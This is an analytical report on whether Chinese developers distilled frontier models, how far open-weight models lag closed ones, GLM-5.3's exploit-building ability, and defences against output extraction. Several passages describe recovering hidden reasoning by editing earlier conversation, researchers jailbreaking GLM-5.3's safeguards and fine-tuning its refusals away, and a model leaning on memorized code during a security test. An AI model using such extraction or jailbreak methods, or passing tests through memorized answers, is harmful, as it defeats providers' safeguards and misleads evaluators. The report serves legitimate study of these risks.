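To measure this, they compared answers on 30 expert-level questions by counting sequences of one to three tokens that also appeared in the first 100 tokens of the other model's answer. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and scored the closest match, with and without the borrowed words. Inkling was the control.

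| Model answering | Source of opening words and comparison answer | Science and maths: without → with | Other subjects: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

Only Kimi K3's shift towards Opus was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It appeared on 29 of the 30 questions. The controls make it unlikely that opening words from just any model would have had the same effect.

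But the table also shows that Kimi K3 normally sounds much more like Inkling than like Opus. On science and maths, it resembled Inkling more without help (0.337) than it resembled Opus with help (0.305). This may be partly because Inkling was trained on Kimi K2.5's answers. That training also makes Inkling an awkward control, since it shares a source with Kimi K3.

The effect on the reasoning itself was smaller. Panfilov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Kimi K3's reasoning from Opus's by style, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Giving Kimi K3 the first four words of Opus's reasoning lowered the classifier's score only from 0.99 to 0.97. The first four words of Kimi K2.5's reasoning lowered it to 0.96, so on this measure the shift towards Opus's style wasn't specific to Opus's words. The score for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, fell further,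 from 0.99 to 0.94, and the model picked up phrases typical of Opus, such as "hmm let me reconsider". Inkling and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no comparable shift.

Kimi K3's median reasoning length also fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500 after Opus's opening words, closer to Opus's own median of 1,100. Those four words can't specify how long to reason, so the change must reflect something Kimi K3 had already learned. Part of the drop wasn't specific to Opus's words, because Kimi K2.5's opening words reduced the median too, to 3,500.

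They found no sign that Kimi K3 had memorised Opus's reasoning. If a model has probability p of producing an exact passage in one attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

By this measure, Kimi K3 would need around ten billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning. After the borrowed opening, it would need about 400,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's visible answer, while Inkling would need more than 100 trillion.

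Panfilov and colleagues say that none of this can establish distillation. They used few questions, the recovered reasoning may not be exact, and they couldn't control how outside companies ran the models. In The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*, one of them, Joachim Schaeffer, said "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior", but added that it was consistent with distillation.

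The most likely explanation is that Kimi K3's training data included text in which openings like these were followed by answers like Opus's. Moonshot could have got such text from Claude, from traces other people had posted, or from a third model that had learned from Claude. The experiment can't distinguish between these sources, and it didn't measure whether the text made Kimi K3 better at answering questions.

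### Delays after providers tightened their defences

If copying matters a lot, developers should slow down when they can no longer do it. The providers' recent crackdown is something like a natural experiment that tests this. Reuters reported the first results on 26 November 2026, in a story The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Two people told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month and had fallen behind. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Another person said that such safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead as Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to collect. All the sources were anonymous, and each claim about distillation rests on a single person. None said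 how many weeks of delay the safeguards had caused.

The longer delays forecast in the same report have a different cause, a US rule that took effect on 19 November and limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Reuters' sources expected the rule to push GLM-5.5 into 2027, and said the gap between Moonshot's major releases could double to a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. The rule came too late to explain much of the delay to a model due in November, but earlier shortages of computing power could have contributed.

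Moonshot's recent releases don't suggest a company in trouble. In October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes as Kimi K3 with further training. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. That was ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot may have used answers it had collected before the crackdown, so the release doesn't disprove the slowdown.

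Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguishes between pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, and post-training, which refines them for particular tasks. He told VOA that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training, and so should first slow the smaller releases between flagships, while chip limits should have a major effect on the pretraining of the flagships themselves. The releases so far fit this awkwardly, because the late model is a flagship. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came from post-training, arrived three months after Kimi K3, and Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.4 in the same week as the Reuters report. Chan could still be right, since a flagship needs post-training too, but two companies over a few months are too little to tell.

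Moonshot's reported switch to other teacher models creates a further problem. If a company loses access to Claude and turns to Gemini, the delay measures only the time lost by changing teachers. Having no teacher at all could delay the company much longer.

### Main reason or one factor among several

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the US official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's performance and credits original changes to the model's architecture. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's claim that two of these changes made the model more efficient and better at long coding tasks.

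Outsiders can inspect the architecture because Moonshot has published the weights and a technical report. But a developer can train a model with a better architecture on answers copied from another developer's model, in which case both contribute to its capabilities.

Researchers who build models mostly agree that distillation is one factor among several. The Zyphra researcher argues that copied answers only give a model a start, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write the starting examples, as American companies pay theirs, but they copy models because it is cheaper. The researcher also points out that DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without any starting examples when it developed R1, though less efficiently.

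Lambert thinks copied answers play a similar role. He thinks they help most when a developer enters a field where American companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics. He also thinks their share of the final result is shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Unlike the US agencies, he doubts that Kimi K3 gained anything from Claude Fable 5, because Fable 5 came out too late. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks there were too few exchanges to have had much effect.

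These are informed judgements, not measurements, and both men work for organisations that train on other models' answers. In DeepSeek's control experiment, training a student model on R1's text improved it more than reinforcement learning alone did, which gives some reason to think the two men underrate the starting examples. But that student was much smaller than Kimi K3, and DeepSeek didn't report results for a full-scale student trained with both methods.

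Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by contrast, argues that there is no reason to expect companies with little computing power to find new methods faster than companies with a lot, since most of the notable inventions came from OpenAI and Google. If so, Chinese companies must have kept up partly by reproducing what others had done. They could have done this through distillation, but also in other ways, such as reading published papers.

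Part of the disagreement may come from the word "main". Suppose a model scores 20 after pretraining. Training on copied answers alone would raise the score to 30, reinforcement learning alone would raise it to 40, and the two together would raise it to 70, because reinforcement learning builds on what the model learned from the copied answers. Removing the copied answers would eliminate 30 of the 50 points gained, or 60%, and removing reinforcement learning would eliminate 40, or 80%. Both figures are correct because part of the gain depends on both methods. An official could therefore fairly call copying essential to that model even if an engineer fairly attributed most of the improvement to other training.

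The estimated contribution of copying also depends on how long the developer has to adjust to losing access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be "a temporary setback for some labs", and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data. Zhipu and Moonshot, the two companies that Reuters' sources describe as slowed, are both independent. If the prediction is right, copying could save a company several months this year but very little time after it has built a replacement.

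### Data that would settle it

Fully settling the dispute would take more than training a model twice, once with the copied answers and once with a substitute of the same cost. The effects of copying and reinforcement learning may depend on each other, so the developer would need four versions: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. It would also have to test them on both long tasks and short questions, and repeat at least the smaller runs to see how much the scores vary by chance.

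An independent group could do this at a modest scale with an open model that has had only pretraining. It could first train one copy on a closed model's answers (with permission) and another on examples written by people, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the difference between the copies disappeared, the Zyphra researcher's view would look much stronger. If it persisted, or grew with the size of the model, that would favour the US official's view.

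To estimate how much copying contributed to the models in dispute, outsiders would need records of where the post-training data came from and copies of the model saved before and after each stage. Moonshot could release such copies of Kimi K3 without publishing the data. Researchers could then use a proper earlier version as the comparison in Rawat and colleagues' test, and run ordinary benchmarks to measure how many points each stage added.

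## Measurements of how quickly capabilities reach downloadable models

The open-weight lag is the delay before a closed model's capability appears in a downloadable model. Recent estimates range from about three to eight months, depending on the model and the test.

### How to count the lag

Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some test. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds the earliest date T on which any closed model had scored at least S, and subtracts:

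lag = D − T.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Closed models had passed that score by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

This rule slightly favors open models. Closed models' scores rise in jumps, so Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro even though Kimi scored two points lower.

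The rule also leaves out what closed models have gained since date T, so the lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June Claude Fable 5 was at 60.

### Current estimates

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, in Epoch AI's index. Epoch's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The one-month change is probably too small to call a trend, since even a single model's score is quite uncertain. For example, Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3.

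The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. The other was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

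The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, ran its own evaluation of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports separate results for hacking and overall ability, and the table shows how far behind the model was on each.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
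| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The lag for one model doubles between the first row and the last. GLM-5.2 did worst on the longest task, as you would expect if small error rates compound over many steps. AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or planning.

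The estimated lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, varies similarly between tests. AISI put it five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months in overall ability.

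The newest figures come from Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*. On 16 October 2026, Epoch put the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Both lags are longer than the four months Epoch estimated in May, but they cover particular skills, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used other organisations' data to estimate a lag of four to eight months, and nearly all later estimates fall in that range.

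### What can distort the figures

A model that has seen a test's questions or answers during training may get an inflated score, a problem called contamination. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a related problem found by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. A model that remembers the original can compare the two versions and notice what changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

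GLM-5.3 sometimes got its first clue from memory and sometimes only used memory to support something it had already found, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of its successes were false. Irregular has seen closed models do the same. Contamination shortens the measured lag only if it helps the open model more than the closed one. That could easily happen with public tests, because the open model usually comes out later, giving its developer more time to collect discussions of the answers.

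A small distortion in a model's score can greatly change the measured lag. If two of Kimi K2.6's points came from memorized answers, its true score would be 149.6. GPT-5 had already reached 150.0 in August 2025, so the lag would be more than eight months instead of five.

Some testing methods make open models look worse than they are. AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, and other companies' services may compress or misconfigure a model. AISI also made no special effort to improve the models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability as a result.

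Release dates can also understate how far ahead closed developers are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a company holds a closed model for three months before release, it is three months further ahead than the public dates show.

Which date to use depends on the question. Comparing the companies' technical ability requires the date each finished its model, which outsiders rarely know. AISI is more interested in how long defenders have to prepare, and that time starts when defenders can use the closed model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

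### Falling training costs

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published any weights, because training gets cheaper as chips improve and better methods need less computation to reach the same result. In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects of this. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can train a better model for the same money.

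If the cost of reaching some level of ability starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years it is

C = C₀ / rᵗ,

and the time it takes to fall to C is

t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln r.

A training run that costs $100 million has to become 100 times cheaper before somebody with $1 million can afford it. If the cost falls threefold a year, that takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold a year, it takes about 2.6 years.

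If the company that spent $100 million spends the same amount again at the end of the period, it gets a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. So the developer with $1 million reaches the old frontier, but the leader is still ahead and still discovers each new capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown thought this gives leaders and governments some time to find out what a capability can do before it becomes widely available.

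Public release can shorten that time sharply. After a four-month lag, the same training run would still cost about $69 million at the slower rate and $55 million at the faster one. Hardly anyone could afford that, but once one developer has trained a similar model and published the weights, others can use it without paying for the training.

Some open-weight developers also seem to have used far less training compute than falling compute requirements alone would predict. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, it should have fallen by a factor of only about 2.3 in that time. Copying and better engineering could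 each account for part of the difference, but Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the difference may be much smaller.

### The cost of running a model

Somebody who downloads a model still needs a computer with enough memory to hold it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has the same design, according to SiliconANGLE. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. This saves computation but not memory, because the next word may need different parameters.

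At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up 753 gigabytes. The gaming card that ran the hobbyist's Claude-style Qwen model has 24 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3 would need 32 such cards. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce that to 16, probably with some loss of quality. A server with eight data-centre chips is more practical. Eight Nvidia H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, enough for the one-byte version with room left for the text the model is processing.

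Rental prices vary by provider and contract, but at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the server would cost $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a small company or a criminal group could. It is about one 25,000th of the cost of the $100 million training run in the example above. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* is right that running GLM-5.3 properly takes an enormous amount of computing power by home standards, though it takes very little compared with training a model.

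Most users don't need their own server, because they can pay a company to run the model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Paying a hosting company for each use is cheaper, but the company can keep records, screen requests and close accounts. Open weights let people avoid these controls by running the model on their own server, or on one rented from a company that doesn't check what its customers do.

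Capabilities eventually reach models small enough to run without a server. In August 2025, Epoch found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. So a capability might take several months to reach any downloadable model and several more to reach one that runs at home. But Epoch's estimate came from general tests, and a small model may do worse on long tasks or obscure facts than its average score suggests.

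### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In July, AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed unusually large gains in hacking ability. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August.

Fasano and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, reported on 29 September that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner didn't intend, such as read private files. They used ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview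 in 56. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test, and Mythos did so in 6, according to Tom's Hardware. These numbers are too small to rank the two models. But Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored zero, so GLM-5.3 does seem to have gained a skill that open-weight models lacked. Because the test is private, its tasks are also less likely to have been in the models' training data.

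Others have also tested the model, which is useful because Anthropic has an interest in the result. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once each, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security reports that closed models began to show similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

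Other results suggest that "matches Mythos" is too strong. Epoch's lag estimate of six to seven months would place GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch's index averages several tests, so GLM-5.3 could equal Mythos Preview at building browser exploits and still trail it at hacking in general.

Zhipu's own figures also show a gap, though with a newer model. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. These scores are much higher than 50 out of 410, probably because they give credit for partial progress towards an exploit. On a test of finding flaws, the two were almost equal, at 84.5% and 83.8%. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5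 finished 247. Nobody had independently verified these results when Zhipu published them, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its rival's lead.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, released in July, and found it far behind at building exploits. CAISI gave it 32% on ExploitBench, already better than GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Zhipu says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got the improvement from further training in longer and more varied tasks. If so, a developer that already has a good base model can add a dangerous skill in about two months, and an average lag measured in the spring may be a poor guide to a particular skill in the autumn.

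### Safeguards after release

Zhipu delayed publishing the weights by about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the safeguards. It said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Of these, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and none of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. They also altered a copy of the model so that it refused only 6% of harmful requests but could still do most of its normal work. A 20 November 2026 congressional report by the House Homeland Security Committee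 and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of removing such a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Compared with building the model, that's almost nothing. Many users won't have to pay even that, because other people already post altered versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face, often for legitimate security testing. And Irregular, which used the official version, reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks, so for some kinds of request there may be little to remove. (Irregular's tests and Anthropic's used different requests, which could explain why they found such different rates of refusal.)

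### Who uses the models

The two House committees spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and consulted AI developers, security executives and federal agencies. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

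"Widely used" is hard to quantify, and the committees say that much of the use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside a product without telling its customers where it came from. Download counts don't reliably measure use either, because one download can serve a million customers while another is never used. Examples from three companies can show how firms choose a model, but they are too few to estimate what share of firms choose a Chinese one.

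The committees also call China's open-weight releases a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and they compare it with the spread of Huawei's network equipment. As evidence, they cite both a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and licences that now require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

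The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Replacing a model that a company has built into its products can take months, as the committees say. But AISI points out that a developer can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once someone has a copy, so a company that depends on one mostly risks losing access to later versions. The committees' fifth finding, that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, is a separate worry. The committees' report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of the evidence.

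Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this overstates the benefit because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

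Their disagreement is mostly about speed, and one of Epoch's experiments bears on it. When Firefox's developers publish a security fix, anyone can study it to work out the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Defenders could use the same model to find the flaws first, but they can't protect a user who hasn't received the update. Getting updates to users sooner would help whether or not anyone restricts the model.

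### From a download to an attack

A person with a capable model still has to get it to do something in the real world. In AISI's simulated network, which had no defenders, GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32. GLM-5.3 failed 10 of Irregular's 13 scenarios. In Anthropic's cheapest demonstration, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40. This took only eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, but that person was probably a specialist who knew which flaws to start from.

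An exploit is also only one part of a crime. The attacker has to choose a victim, get in without being noticed, find something valuable and get paid for it. AI can help with those tasks too, and the most detailed public evidence concerns closed models. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 in which hackers used hosted versions of Claude, so they didn't need to download a model. One group, apparently Russian spies, planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

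Anthropic can see what happens on its own service, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with any provider, so these cases don't show that closed models cause more harm than open ones. Investigators would have to find the downloaded model on the attacker's computer or infer its use from traces on the victim's systems.

The case closest to documented harm from an open-weight model comes from South Korea. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used an open-source Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Penetration testing means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

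That description doesn't establish how the attacker reached the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also sells access through an API, and other companies host its models. "Open-source" describes the testing tool, and a downloadable tool may still send its requests to a company's servers. If the attacker ran a private copy, no provider could have interrupted the misuse. If the requests went through DeepSeek's API, the company could have kept records and closed the account, and the case would look more like the misuse of Claude.

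It's also unclear how much the model contributed. Anthropic notes that public attack tools such as PentAGI now automate much of the work of organising an AI-run attack, so the tool may have mattered as much as the model. Weak security at the banks could have mattered more than either. To judge what DeepSeek's release added, investigators would need the attacker's logs and would have to determine whether the same person could have broken in with a closed model or older tools.

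## Tests of defences against extraction

A provider can defend against extraction by limiting or altering what the model returns, monitoring its traffic for extraction, marking answers so that it can recognise a copy later, or checking who its customers are. People who propose a defence usually test it against only a few attacks, so a good result may depend on which attacks they chose.

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues is a useful check on this because it also covers ten defences and tests most of them against the same three attacks, each using 1,000 queries to a Qwen teacher. SeqKD trains on the teacher's full answers, and SODA and QEDKS are more elaborate versions of it.

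The students probably learned very little, though QEDKS trained its student much harder than SeqKD did. This weakens the results, because it is hard to tell whether a defence hinders learning or a watermark passes to the student when the student barely learns. Liu and colleagues also report only one run of each combination, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

### Returning less of the answer

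*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of simple defences. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, answered 10,000 questions, and a smaller Qwen model was trained on the answers each defence let through. Jiang also measured how each defence changed the teacher's own scores, since honest customers would receive the same altered answers. The last column below applies Jiang's reported losses to the teacher's normal score.

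| What the provider did | Student, maths | Student, programming | Teacher's maths score as customers would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | About 68% |
| Paraphrased answers heavily | 69.4% | 90.2% | About 72% |
| Gave wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | About 60% |
| Removed the working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

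All four defences lowered maths scores more for customers than for the copier. The programming test has only 164 problems, so the small rises in that column are probably noise.

Removing the working was the only defence that seriously reduced the student's performance. But the teacher's own score fell to 12.6%, which is strange because deleting the steps shouldn't make a correct answer wrong. The filter may have deleted or damaged many of the final answers too. If so, the student trained on bad answers, and the experiment exaggerates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone. Jiang instead attributes the student's poor performance to its having learned to skip steps.

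Hiding reasoning traces is a milder defence. The model still reasons at length, but the customer sees only the final answer, which can include whatever working they need. OpenAI's internal comparison suggests that the copier loses some of the benefit of copying, but not all of it. Hiding can also fail. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from three providers' models.

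Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule meant to make it harder to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. When a developer's software uses Claude over several turns, Anthropic returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", and the software sends the block back with the next message. Anthropic found that people could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude reveal what the block contained. Its API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before the block have changed.

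The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Older accounts are exempt on those four models, including any used for extraction.

Honest developers edit conversations too. They summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic has built replacements for some of these methods. Developers can also drop the affected blocks, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may produce many more tokens, which customers pay for. On some models, a separate rule stops an account from using thinking blocks that an unlinked account created, so a copier can't easily move saved conversations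 to a new account after a ban.

Anthropic gives no figures for how much either rule reduces distillation. Reuters' sources blamed tighter safeguards for delays at two Chinese developers, but didn't say which safeguards.

### Writing answers that teach badly

A provider can change the wording of an answer instead of withholding part of it. In Jiang's test, heavy paraphrasing did nothing to protect the teacher model. Wrong answers hurt the student model mainly in conversation, where its rating fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. The copier in this test kept every answer, but one who checked the maths or ran the code could have discarded many of the wrong ones.

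Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more selective. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. This method shifts the choice towards words that would make a student worse. The provider can't see the copier's student, so it uses a stand-in model to estimate the harm h_i that training on word i would do. In simplified form, the new probability is

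p′_i = p_i · exp(λh_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(λh_j),

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λh is 0 for the likelier word and 1 for the other. The less likely word's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64. If both words fit, the customer loses little. But a higher λ pushes the model towards words it considers poor, and every customer's answers get worse.

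Two other defences in the benchmark have the same aim. DOGe retrains the model's output layer to make its answers harder to learn from. Trace rewriting, which Ma and colleagues published in 2026, rewrites each answer before the customer sees it. The table gives the students' average accuracy on six tests.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
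| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS student's score by 3.5 points and made its answers much less like the teacher's, but had almost no effect on the other students. DOGe slightly helped the QEDKS student. Trace rewriting lowered all three scores by less than a point each.

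Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack uses the answers. The amount of training is at least as plausible a reason, because the only student whose performance clearly fell was the one trained the most. The defences might therefore work better against a serious extraction campaign than the table indicates. The benchmark doesn't measure how much the defences harm honest users, and without that figure a provider can't tell whether even the 3.5 points would be worthwhile.

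### Sharing randomness between accounts

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), a method by Diao and colleagues, is designed to make a large collection of answers less varied without changing the quality of each answer. Chatbots use random numbers to help choose their words. Under LADS, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers, so one account's third question about quadratic equations gets the same random numbers as every other account's third question about them.

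A person with one account never gets the same random numbers twice, so their answers vary as usual, but a copier who sends similar questions through many accounts gets answers that resemble one another.

In the simplest version there are no questions, and each account only asks for another sample. If K accounts each take T samples, the copier normally has KT independent samples. Under LADS, every account gets the same T samples. The bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data grows from about 1/√(KT) to 1/√T. With 100 accounts taking 1,000 samples each, the copier has 1,000 different samples instead of 100,000, and the bound is ten times larger. When there are questions, the protection is strongest if the copier has many more accounts than groups of questions.

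They tested LADS with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher that answered ten wordings of each question.

| Student | Test | Before training | After ordinary answers | After LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | School maths | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competition maths | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Competition maths | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
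| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of what each student would have gained. (The paper's text claims larger losses on school maths than its own table of results supports.)

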